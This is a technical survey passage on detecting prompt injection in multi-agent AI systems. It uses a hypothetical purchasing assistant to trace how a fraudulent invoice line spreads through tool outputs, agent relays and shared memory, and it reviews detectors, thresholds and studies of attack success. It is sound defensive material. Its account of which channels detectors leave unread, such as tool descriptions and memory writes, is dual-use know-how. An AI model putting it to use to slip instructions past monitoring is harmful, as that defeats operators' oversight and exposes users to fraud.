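# Detecting prompt injection across the channels of multi-agent systems

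## Prompt injection, agent systems and detectors

Prompt injection is text that someone without authority over a language-model system puts into the model's input, worded so that the model acts on it. Examples include commands that a customer types into a shop's chat window to make the assistant abandon its instructions, and a command that a stranger plants in a web page the assistant will later read.

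Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the software around them combines what look like separate messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a chat template joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results, and marks each part with its role. Only these markers distinguish an operator's instruction from a sentence in somebody's email. The network has no separate input for data and processes everything with the same attention mechanism. Developers can train models to give less weight to commands that follow a tool marker, but Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents under attack, judged that such techniques were not foolproof and might offer no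 guarantee where security is critical.

A prompt injection is direct if it comes in as user input, and indirect if it is in other content that the system reads. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic study of prompt injection, which covered the direct kind. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind to the literature in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that the attacker need not be the user. They found that text hidden from a person viewing a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar when it read the page. They also described injections delivered by email, in poisoned documents and in a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into the chat. The pasted snippet arrives as user input even though the user means no harm, so "direct" describes where the text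 entered, not who wrote it.

Greshake and colleagues also observed that some systems of the time did not filter input that arrived through retrieval. A detector that checks only chat messages will miss an injection in a retrieved web page.

### A purchasing assistant and one invoice

A hypothetical purchasing assistant at a manufacturing firm illustrates a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents divide a task and pass text to one another. An orchestrator agent assigns subtasks to the others and combines their results. A web-research agent looks up suppliers, a mailbox agent reads the purchasing inbox, and a payments agent can make bank transfers. All four share a memory that persists across sessions.

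An employee asks the assistant to pay the September invoice from a packaging supplier if it matches the order. (The banking tasks in AgentDojo include a similar request, to pay the bill in a text file.) The invoice is a PDF attached to an email. Someone at the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, has added a line to the invoice claiming that the bank account has changed and asking the assistant to pay the new one. A channel is a route by which text reaches a model's context. The table follows the invoice through the system.

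| Handover | What passes | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to orchestrator | The request | User input |
| Orchestrator to mailbox agent | The subtask: find the invoice | Message from another agent |
| Mail tool to mailbox agent | The email and the text of the PDF | Tool output |
| Mailbox agent to orchestrator | A summary of the invoice | Message from another agent |
| Orchestrator to web-research agent | Supplier's name and web address, copied from the invoice | Message from another agent |
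| Web tool to web-research agent | The supplier's own site | Tool output |
| Web-research agent to orchestrator | A report on the supplier | Message from another agent |
| Orchestrator to shared memory | A supplier record with an account number | None yet: a write |
| Shared memory to payments agent, now or in a later session | The same record | Memory entry |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Payee, amount, account and reference, as fields | Message from another agent |
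| Payments agent to payment tool | The same fields, as arguments | None: an action |
| Payment tool to payments agent | A confirmation that repeats the reference | Tool output |
| Payments agent to orchestrator | A note that the payment went out | Message from another agent |
| Orchestrator to employee | The result | None: the answer |

The table omits the search queries that the agents send to the mail and web tools, because these queries only carry text out of a model's context and don't move money.

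The supplier's line first enters a model's context through the mail tool's output, not through anything the employee typed. It then spreads by relay, which means that one agent passes text to another, either verbatim or as a summary. By the time it reaches the payments agent, it may be only a number in an account field, in a message that carries the orchestrator's name. Unless the system was built to keep the number's provenance (a record of where it came from and which components have handled it), that information is lost. If the new account number is also saved to the shared memory, this is memory poisoning, in which attacker-written content is stored where a later session can read it.

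*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) names four trust boundaries that coding assistants should maintain: between user and agent, between agent and tool, between one tool and another, and between past and present sessions. The invoice crosses the last three. The list has no boundary between agents, although the paper's taxonomy mentions agent-to-agent spread. In the purchasing assistant, six of the fourteen handovers are messages between agents.

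### Four kinds of detector and what each reads

A detector reads text, or the internal state of a model that has read the text, and returns a verdict or a score. An inspection point is the place where it does this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors, describes the common arrangement for agents, in which the detector screens each tool output before it enters the agent's context. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task and asks a human.

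**Pattern rules** search the raw characters of a text for keywords and regular expressions written by a developer. Shire and Kim's rule set covers phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoding. It flags a text on a single match and gives no score, while other tools attach severity labels to their patterns and combine them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the approach as fast and highly precise on known attack wording. The rules can miss attacks that are worded differently. On an ordinary test set, Shire and Kim's rules flagged only 3.5% of the injections, with no false alarms. On 1,472 harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled instructions, they flagged 22.9%. Shire and Kim wrote the rules as a minimal baseline, so a maintained commercial set should catch more, but harmless documents that mention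 security, such as a training supplier's invoices, could still be flagged.

**Small trained classifiers** learn from labelled examples instead. The simplest one that Shire and Kim trained counts single words and word pairs, gives rarer ones more weight, and combines the weighted counts using logistic regression. The larger ones start from a compact pretrained language model, such as DistilBERT or DeBERTa, and adjust it on about 27,000 labelled prompts. Both kinds output a number between 0 and 1. Most released classifiers receive one piece of text and no information about the task it belongs to. They also have short windows. Those that Liu tested take between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and many cut off the rest, so a line planted on page nine of a supplier contract may never reach the classifier. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do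 but raise more false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection.

**Language models as judges** can take in more context. Liu gave a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. This question suits the invoice example, because "pay into this account" is suspicious or ordinary depending on what the employee wanted. However, the judge's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran four versions of a judge's prompt on the same 10,054 texts. The version that flagged the fewest texts caught 11% of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts. The version that flagged the most caught 93% and flagged 18.9%, including 91.1% of the harmless emails from one benchmark, which would make the mailbox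 agent unusable.

Fomin treats each prompt as a single fixed setting that can't be tuned smoothly. This holds for a judge that returns only yes or no, but Liu obtained a score like a classifier's by reading the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" relative to "No" as its first word. A judge is also vulnerable to injection because it is a language model reading the attacker's text. Debenedetti and colleagues refused to use a model to grade their experiments because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too.

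**Probes** do not read the text. They read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes the text. Fomin takes the vector of activations *h* at the final layer of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message, and computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the weights *w* and the offset *b* come from labelled examples. This is a linear probe: one weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes a variant that compares two readings, one after the model has processed only the user's task and one after it has processed the full input. If the invoice is mere data, the second reading should differ from the first in a harmless way; if the invoice has introduced a task of its own, the difference should show it.

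A probe on the agent's own model adds almost no computation because, as *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) notes, it reuses activations the model has already computed. That paper also compared its probe with a text classifier from the firm Protect AI on a set of difficult harmless cases. A random injected input scored above a random harmless one 99.3% of the time with the probe and 70.9% of the time with the classifier. Fomin found a smaller lead over the best usable judge, with the probe catching 68.2% of indirect injections and the judge 46.0% when both flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. In both cases, the researchers had trained the probes and chosen the test data themselves. A firm that rents its model through a closed interface can't use such a probe because it can't see the activations. It can run a smaller open model alongside and probe that one, as Fomin suggests, but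 that probe doesn't read the activations of the model making the payments.

With any kind of detector, a team has to decide which text to check. *AlignSentinel* (2026) follows what it calls standard practice, checking the user's prompt for direct injection and the tool's response for indirect injection. In the purchasing assistant, this would leave the summaries the agents send each other and the supplier record in memory unchecked.

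### True positives, false positives and the threshold

The system turns a score into a decision by flagging everything that scores at or above a threshold. As an example with invented counts, suppose the purchasing team tests a classifier at two thresholds on 200 documents with a planted instruction and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged at 0.5 | Passed at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.9 | Passed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
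| 200 injected documents | 160 | 40 | 110 | 90 |
| 1,000 harmless documents | 50 | 950 | 10 | 990 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, or detection rate) is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags, here 160 of 200 (80%) at the lower threshold and 55% at the higher. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 5% and 1%. The TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 55%. Researchers like this figure because it lets them compare detectors at the same FPR. A detection rate means little without a fixed FPR. For example, Fomin tested a classifier from the company deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

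Even at a 1% FPR, most flags are false alarms when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand carries an injection, 100,000 documents contain 100 attacks. At the higher threshold, the classifier flags 55 of them along with 999 harmless documents, so about one flag in twenty is real. At the lower threshold, fewer than one flag in sixty is real. False alarms also accumulate within a task. The purchasing assistant adds text to a model's context eleven times while paying one invoice. With a detector at each of those points, a 1% FPR and independent errors, about 10% of harmless invoices would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹¹). At a 5% FPR, 43% would.

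A threshold chosen for one detector does not carry over to another, even when the two are nearly identical. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the best threshold for each on the same validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

TPR measures a detector only on the inputs it receives. Detection coverage is the share of attacks across all channels that at least one detector flags. If half of the attacks arrive through channels that no detector monitors, a TPR of 80% on the other half gives 40% coverage.

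### Missed by the detector, ignored by the agent

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. It measures the whole system, and each study defines the goal for itself. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once it gets past the detector, and they state that this does not mean the model behind it will obey. Debenedetti and colleagues count it only if the agent carries out the malicious action, which a program verifies by checking the environment afterwards, for example whether an email was sent or money was moved. The same percentage from the two papers would therefore describe different events.

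An injection can pass every detector and still fail because the agent carries on with the user's task. Hofer and colleagues attacked agents with automatically refined injections, with no separate detector to block them. Their stronger method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against OpenAI's GPT-5.

A low ASR can reflect a weak model or strict scoring rather than resistance to injection. In the 2024 tests of Debenedetti and colleagues, Cohere's Command R+ had an ASR of about 1%, compared with about 48% for GPT-4o, but it completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Models that weak often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Strict scoring can also hide harm. One injection was meant to make a travel agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but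 the official success rate for that goal was 0% because scoring required both.

The purchasing team therefore needs to record both whether a detector flagged each test attack and what the agent then did. If the agent acts on 5% of the 90 injected documents that passed at the higher threshold, four or five fraudulent payments go out. If the firm later moves the payments agent to a cheaper model that acts on 45% of them, about forty go out, even though the detector's TPR is still 55%.

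## List the channels and check which ones a detector reads

A team can find out which channels a detector covers by working backwards from each agent. The team lists every piece of text that the software puts into the agent's context, traces each piece to whoever could have written it, and marks where a detector reads it on the way.

The log of what the software sends to the model is a better guide to the channels than an architecture diagram. In the purchasing assistant, the log for one invoice would contain the eleven additions counted earlier. It would also contain text unrelated to the invoice, because the software gives the model a plain-language description of each tool before an agent can pick one. If another company runs the supplier-lookup tool and writes its description, that company's text is in the web-research agent's context before anyone types a request.

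A team can check each route by putting a different random, harmless string into each channel as a marker, running an ordinary task, and searching for the markers in the text that the detector received. In a long document, one marker on the first page and another on the last can show whether the detector received the whole text. If the team has switched on one detector for user input and another for the mail tool, the record for the purchasing assistant might look like this:

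| Route | Who could have written the text | What a detector receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to orchestrator | The employee, or the author of anything pasted in | All of it | Marker found |
| Email and PDF to mailbox agent | Anyone who can send the firm an email | The first 512 tokens | First-page marker found, last-page marker missing |
| Web page to web-research agent | The site's owner, or a visitor who can post there | Nothing | Marker missing |
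| Tool description to web-research agent | The company that runs the tool | Nothing | Marker missing |
| Summary to orchestrator | The mailbox agent, repeating what it read | Nothing | Marker missing |
| Supplier record to payments agent | Any agent or program that can write to the store | Nothing | Marker missing |

Guardrails can cover fewer channels than a product's settings suggest. According to OpenAI's documentation for building agents, input guardrails (checks that a developer attaches to an agent) run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails run on the function tools they are attached to. An input guardrail would therefore read only one of the purchasing assistant's eleven additions, the employee's request. Adding guardrails to the mail, web and payment tools would raise the number to four. Coverage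 can also differ between products from the same company. A separate OpenAI library, Guardrails, runs its prompt-injection check before and after each tool call but runs its jailbreak check at the agent's input and output.

Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four inspection points: user input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. According to Microsoft's documentation, its injection detector, Prompt Shields, checks user input and tool responses for instructions hidden in documents. The four points don't include memory entries or messages between agents. Whether a detector can read memory depends on how the developers connected the memory to the agent. If the payments agent fetches the supplier record by calling a tool, the record arrives as a tool response and a detector can read it. If the software pastes the record straight into the prompt, there is no tool response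 to inspect.

### Places, forms and timing

Lists of attack channels often mix places, forms and timing. User input, tool outputs, agent messages and memory are places where text enters a context. JSON fields and encodings are forms that the text can take in any of those places. "Multi-turn" describes timing, because the attacker spreads the attack over several messages or sessions.

Putting channels and attack techniques in one list leaves gaps in a test. Suppose a detector catches plain sentences in memory and encoded text in user input. The team ticks "memory" and "encoding", although nobody has tried encoded text in memory. A grid makes this gap visible. The cells below give examples of what a tester would examine in the purchasing assistant.

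| Place | Plain sentences | Structured fields | Encoded or hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | A typed request | A pasted order form | A pasted encoded string |
| Tool output | The body of an email | The payee field of an invoice | Text that a person can't see on the page |
| Tool description | The sentence that explains the tool | The name of a parameter | Invisible characters in the description |
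| Message from another agent | A summary of an invoice | The account field in a payment request | An encoded string that the summary repeats |
| Memory entry | A note about a supplier | The account number in a record | An encoded string from an earlier session |

Each cell needs two tests, one with the whole attack in a single piece and one with the attack spread over time. That makes thirty tests, but few systems need them all. The last row doesn't apply to an agent without memory, and *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, similarly marks an attack class as inapplicable when an agent lacks the interface for it. The place where an attacker plants text can also differ from the route by which it reaches the agent, and *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for terminal agents, uses a separate set of terms for each.

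A team with limited time should start with channels where outsiders can write and the receiving agent can do damage. For the purchasing assistant, those are invoices and emails, followed by the supplier record that the payments agent relies on. In each cell, the team should record how many attacks it tried, how many of those a detector read, how many the detector flagged, and how often the agent acted on an attack. It should also record how many harmless texts it tried, how many a detector read, and how many were flagged. An untested cell should stay blank, even if the next cell has a good result.

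### Unread and unrecognised attacks

An attack can get past detection because no detector read it, or because a detector read it and scored it below the threshold. The two misses look the same in a final report but need different fixes. An unread channel needs an inspection point, while an attack that scored too low calls for a better detector, a lower threshold (with more false alarms), or a limit on what the agent can do afterwards.

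A detector can miss an attack because it never received the text or because it failed to recognise the attack. The detector's input log shows whether the text reached it. If the attack isn't in the log, the same text can be given to the detector directly. If the detector flags it, a new inspection point would have caught the attack. Otherwise, the channel needs both a new inspection point and a detector that can recognise the attack. Text beyond the end of a classifier's window counts as unread, even if the dashboard lists the channel as protected.

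Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, provides a detailed example of following an attack through a system. The study comprises 950 runs with five models. In the text experiments, an agent had to summarise some material and email the summary to a supervisor, while the planted text told it to send a report to the attacker as well. Wang gave each injection a random marker, the "canary" of the title, and logged the furthest of four stages that it reached:

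- **Exposed:** the marker appeared in the result of a tool call.
- **Persisted:** an agent wrote the marker to shared memory.
- **Relayed:** a second agent read the marker from that memory.
- **Executed:** the marker appeared in an outgoing action, such as the email to the attacker.

The table gives the number of runs in which the attack reached the last stage, with no defence in place.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
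|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record already in memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Web page or database result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Web page, relayed through memory to a second agent | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request to raise the agent's permissions first | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Wang calls these four attack surfaces, but they don't all differ in where the injected text enters. The relay starts from a web page, as the tool scenario can, and the permissions scenario changes what the text asks for. DeepSeek showed the sharpest contrast, never acting on the poisoned memory record and always acting on the poisoned tool output, so testing only one would have been misleading. Wang suggests that the model trusts stored records less than live tool results, but says that outside observation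 can't confirm this. DeepSeek's memory result held in three batches over 17 days, but all the runs used the same kind of task with the model's randomness set to zero, so they are closer to repetitions of a few attacks than to a sample of many.

The study's overall rates depend on how many runs each scenario received. GPT-4o-mini has an overall ASR of 53%, although it was at 100% in three scenarios and at 0% in the permissions scenario, which had the most runs. Equal weights would give it 75%. DeepSeek would go from 25% to about 51%. (The published counts also disagree slightly: the overall figure for GPT-4o-mini rests on 60 runs and the breakdown on 56.)

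Wang then tested three defences, separately and combined. One was a keyword filter on writes to memory, and another used a second language model to classify the agent's outgoing tool queries. The third, spotlighting, wraps outside text in markers so that the agent can recognise it as data, but it doesn't detect attacks. In the tool and relay scenarios, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded under all four conditions. The exact number of runs is uncertain because Wang reports eight for each combination of model, scenario and defence, which would make 128, but lists only 80 runs with a defence.

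According to Wang, the defences failed because each covered a different channel from the one under attack. This fits the query classifier, which examined what the agent sent out while the injection came in through a tool result. It also explains why the keyword filter could not stop a record that was in memory before the session began. It doesn't explain the relay scenario, where the first agent wrote the marker to memory through the function that the filter monitored. The filter either did not recognise the text or did not work as described. Wang's account also doesn't explain why spotlighting failed, since Wang describes it as wrapping tool results, the channel through which the attack arrived. At least some of these failures therefore look like unrecognised attacks, which a new inspection point would not have fixed.

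The keyword filter did much better in a smaller experiment with PDFs, where it stopped all 12 attacks. Wang concludes that the filter blocks attacks on every surface tested, but the text results contradict this. The PDF runs also show why the record should specify which version of a document a detector receives. DeepSeek acted on tiny white text in all three runs, as it did on visible text, because the PDF parser extracted both. A detector that examined an image of the page would have missed the white text.

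### Who writes to memory and who reads it

Tracking the marker through each stage also shows where an attack stops. In 40 relay runs, the two Claude models never copied the marker into shared memory, so the second agent never saw it. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek copied it every time. An ASR of 0% at the end of the chain could also have come from a second agent that read the attack and ignored it. That difference matters for placing detectors, because the poisoned record would then still be in memory for the next session.

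Wang goes further and argues that Claude's protection works when it writes to memory and not when it reads. The evidence is a single PDF experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it. Haiku carried out the attack in two of three runs (95% confidence interval 21% to 94%), and Wang describes the result as a hypothesis for a larger study. Wang's larger memory experiment suggests the opposite, since Haiku read a poisoned record that it had not written and ignored it 20 times out of 20. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's summary made the instruction look more like a colleague's request, but three runs are too few to tell. The PDF result doesn't justify leaving memory reads unchecked or assuming that a particular model will clean everything it writes.

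Tracking a marker can also miss an injection, because a summary can drop the random string and keep the instruction. In the purchasing assistant, the value to follow is the fraudulent account number, because the payments agent will use it.

A detector that works on some channels may be useless on a new one. Wang trained a classifier on 21 features of how each run unfolded, such as how far the agent's actions drifted from its task. On a mixture of all the scenarios, the classifier ranked a harmful run above a harmless one about 85% of the time. When Wang left one scenario out of training and tested on it, the classifier did so between 39% and 57% of the time, which is roughly chance. Wang attributes part of the 85% to clues about which model was running.

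### The same words in two places

Wang's comparison of channels doesn't show how much of the difference came from the place and how much from the wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording by putting exactly the same text either at the end of a tool's output or at the end of the tool's description, for each pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. They used the AgentDojo test environment with 13 models and four sets of tasks (banking, Slack, travel and office work).

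| Model | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Testing only tool outputs would be most misleading for GPT-5.4, which a tester could reasonably have called safe on that basis. Across the four sets of tasks, all 403 attacks through tool outputs failed, but more than a quarter of the same attacks worked when placed in the tool description.

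Neither tool outputs nor tool descriptions were more dangerous for every model. When Sakib and colleagues ranked the models by ASR in each place, 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on tool outputs barely predicted its rank on tool descriptions. Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of it.

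Each model's weaker place was fairly consistent across different kinds of task. When Sakib and colleagues picked it from three sets of tasks, the choice was right for the remaining set in 76.9% of cases, though with only 13 models the confidence interval is wide (60% to 92%). The choice did not transfer reliably to models from a provider left out of the data, so a team that changes provider should repeat the test in both places.

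The defences depended on the place too. Sakib and colleagues tested them on three models with the banking tasks.

| Defence | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withholding tools, with their descriptions | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

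Repeating the user's request helped against attacks in tool outputs but not against those in tool descriptions. The paper groups spotlighting with this defense, but spotlighting produced a drop of only 0.7 percentage points. Withholding tools stopped every attack but also prevented more than half of the ordinary work.

None of these defences is a detector, and the experiment measured what agents did, so it gives no detection rates. It does show that a detector for tool outputs can miss attacks through the more dangerous channel. The purchasing team should add tool descriptions to its list and recheck them whenever a tool supplier updates them.

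### Calculating coverage

Once the record shows which channels a detector reads, the team can estimate how many attacks it would catch overall. The formula is simple bookkeeping, not a published metric:

coverage = sum over channels of (share of attacks) × (share inspected) × (TPR when inspected)

The share inspected is the percentage of a channel's attacks that reach a detector, rather than the percentage of tools with a detector attached. If the team screens nine out of ten tools but not the mailbox, where most attacks arrive, the share inspected is low.

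In an invented example, the purchasing assistant faces 100 attacks. Twenty come from the user, 50 from tool outputs, 15 from memory, and 15 from outside agents, such as a supplier's sales agent that negotiates with the assistant. The team starts with a detector on user input that has a TPR of 95%, then adds one on tool outputs with a TPR of 70%.

| Where the attack enters | Attacks | Caught with the first detector | Caught with both | Still missed: read | Still missed: unread |
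|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 20 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool output | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Outside agent | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Memory | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 54 | 16 | 30 |

The first detector has an excellent detection rate but catches only 19 of every 100 attacks. The weaker tool-output detector raises coverage to 54%. Even if the team made both perfect, coverage would stop at 70%, because no detector reads the two channels that carry the other 30 attacks. A detector with a TPR of 50% on those channels would catch 15 more attacks. Perfecting the tool-output detector would add the same number but is probably much harder. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which the team should compare before buying anything.

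Each attack counts once, under the channel where it first enters the system. A fraudulent invoice that arrives by email, passes through two summaries and ends up in memory is one attack through a tool output. Counting it four times would inflate the totals for the later channels. The 15 memory attacks in the example therefore first entered the system through memory, perhaps from another program that writes to the same database.

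A later detector may catch an attack that the first one missed, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. The team should measure how many of the first detector's actual misses the later one catches. Multiplying the two miss rates would assume that the detectors' errors are independent, but detectors trained on similar examples will often miss the same text.

### What a test set's headline score hides

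The formula also describes the headline score of any test set, with the author's choice of attacks in place of the real mix. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) uses 55 attacks in eight categories: 12 direct overrides, 8 attempts to run code, 7 to extract data, 6 attacks on output format, 8 obfuscated instructions, 5 attempts to manipulate tools or agents, 6 role-plays and 3 multi-turn attacks. Some of these categories describe an attack's goal, and others its form or timing. The defences screened the user's query or the model's answer in a question-and-answer application, so the result is weak evidence about injections that arrive through tool outputs or memory.

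Hossain and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% with the defences on. Of their 400 trials, 200 had the defences off, and the attack failed in 145 of those. Most of the attacks in the defended trials would therefore probably have failed without the defences.

A detector that missed all three multi-turn attacks but caught the other 52 would still score 94.5%. If half of the set had been multi-turn, it would have scored about 50%. Hossain and colleagues give no separate result for multi-turn attacks, and they say that both these and indirect injections need further study.

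Even three catches out of three would prove little. A detector that misses a share *m* of such attacks catches three independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *m*)³. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is 63%, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 catches out of 29, and bringing it below 5% takes 59 out of 59. Rewordings of one attack don't count separately, because the formula applies only to independent attacks.

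### The real mix of attacks

The weights in the coverage formula should come from real attacks, but the available counts cover only the public web. In 2026, Google searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

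The genuine cases included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files, mostly crude experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media.

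In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. More than half of their 27,860 initial keyword matches were false alarms. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the confirmed injections, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts.

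These numbers can't go directly into the formula. Of the 12,075 injections, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent receives those injections only if its web tool passes the headers to the model. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of cases in their full collection, which adds results from two other search services. Real injections may be that repetitive, but both studies began with lists of known phrases and would have missed injections worded differently.

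Neither study covers private email, messages between agents or memory. The purchasing team therefore has to guess its weights and should calculate coverage for several plausible mixes. With the two detectors from the example, coverage would be 78% if 60 attacks came through user input, 30 through tool outputs and 5 through each of the other channels. It would be 30.5% if 10 came through user input and 30 through each of the others.

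An attacker who knows the system doesn't have to follow any of these mixes. If the attacker can write to the supplier records in memory and no detector reads them, coverage against that attacker is zero.

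## Test detection on direct user input

User input is the natural channel to test first, because developers built most detectors for it. In the purchasing assistant, a direct attack might be an employee's message telling the assistant to ignore the firm's approval limit, or text that an employee has pasted in.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) released a detector together with its training data, which few developers do. The preprint, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), uses the detector's earlier name and describes the training. The training data combines 20 public datasets with 435 texts that a language model wrote in formats the public data lacked, such as spreadsheets and log files. In total, it contains 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Li and Liu trained DeBERTa on these labelled texts for three passes, with a limit of 512 tokens per text.

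A classifier trained this way learns whatever separates the two labels in the pool, which can be the meaning of an attack but also a recurring phrase or the layout of one dataset. If the test texts come from the same datasets, the same features separate the labels there too, and the score is high. *PromptSentinel-X*, a classifier from 2026, reached 98.5% accuracy with a 0.5% FPR on 465 test records. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes such results to the similarity between training and test data.

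### Hold out whole datasets

Fomin measured how much of a high score depends on this match. The study, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, used 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety rules), attempts to extract secrets, indirect injections, openly harmful requests and ordinary text.

Fomin first tested the linear probe in the usual way, splitting the pooled texts at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then merged two datasets that were nearly the same and, for each dataset in turn, trained the probe on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Fomin calls this leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

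With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. (AUC is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless text.) The drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 shows where the losses were:

| Dataset | Contents | Other texts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
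| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result would matter most to the purchasing team. The Enron emails are all harmless, so any email the probe flags is a false positive. The FPR was 0.8% when the probe had trained on Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

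A separate classifier could identify a text's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the source often reveals whether a text is an attack. This can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both. Fomin also found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features depended for their usefulness on a particular dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

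Some of the drop in AUC may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which aren't directly comparable. But a firm usually sets one threshold for all its traffic, so a shift in scores would also hurt its detection.

A team that trains its own detector can repeat this test. A team that uses someone else's detector often can't find out which datasets it was trained on, so the team should test it with attacks written for the test and harmless messages from the team's own logs.

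### Set the threshold for rare attacks

As the earlier example with 100,000 documents showed, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where *p* is the share of inputs that contain an injection. If one message in 1,000 is injected, a detector with a TPR of 82% at a 1% FPR is right in about 8% of its alarms.

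On a balanced test set, where half of the inputs are attacks, 82 of every 83 alarms from the same detector would be real, or 98.8%. Precision (the share of alarms that are real) and accuracy both depend on *p*, so neither figure from a balanced test applies to real traffic. Accuracy is also a poor guide in real traffic, because a detector that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark and a detector of the same name, with an evaluation designed around this problem. The researchers choose a target FPR, score a large set of texts, and then look for a threshold whose FPR is close to the target. The first two columns below give the results of their best detector, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The other columns apply those rates to 100,000 messages that include 100 attacks.

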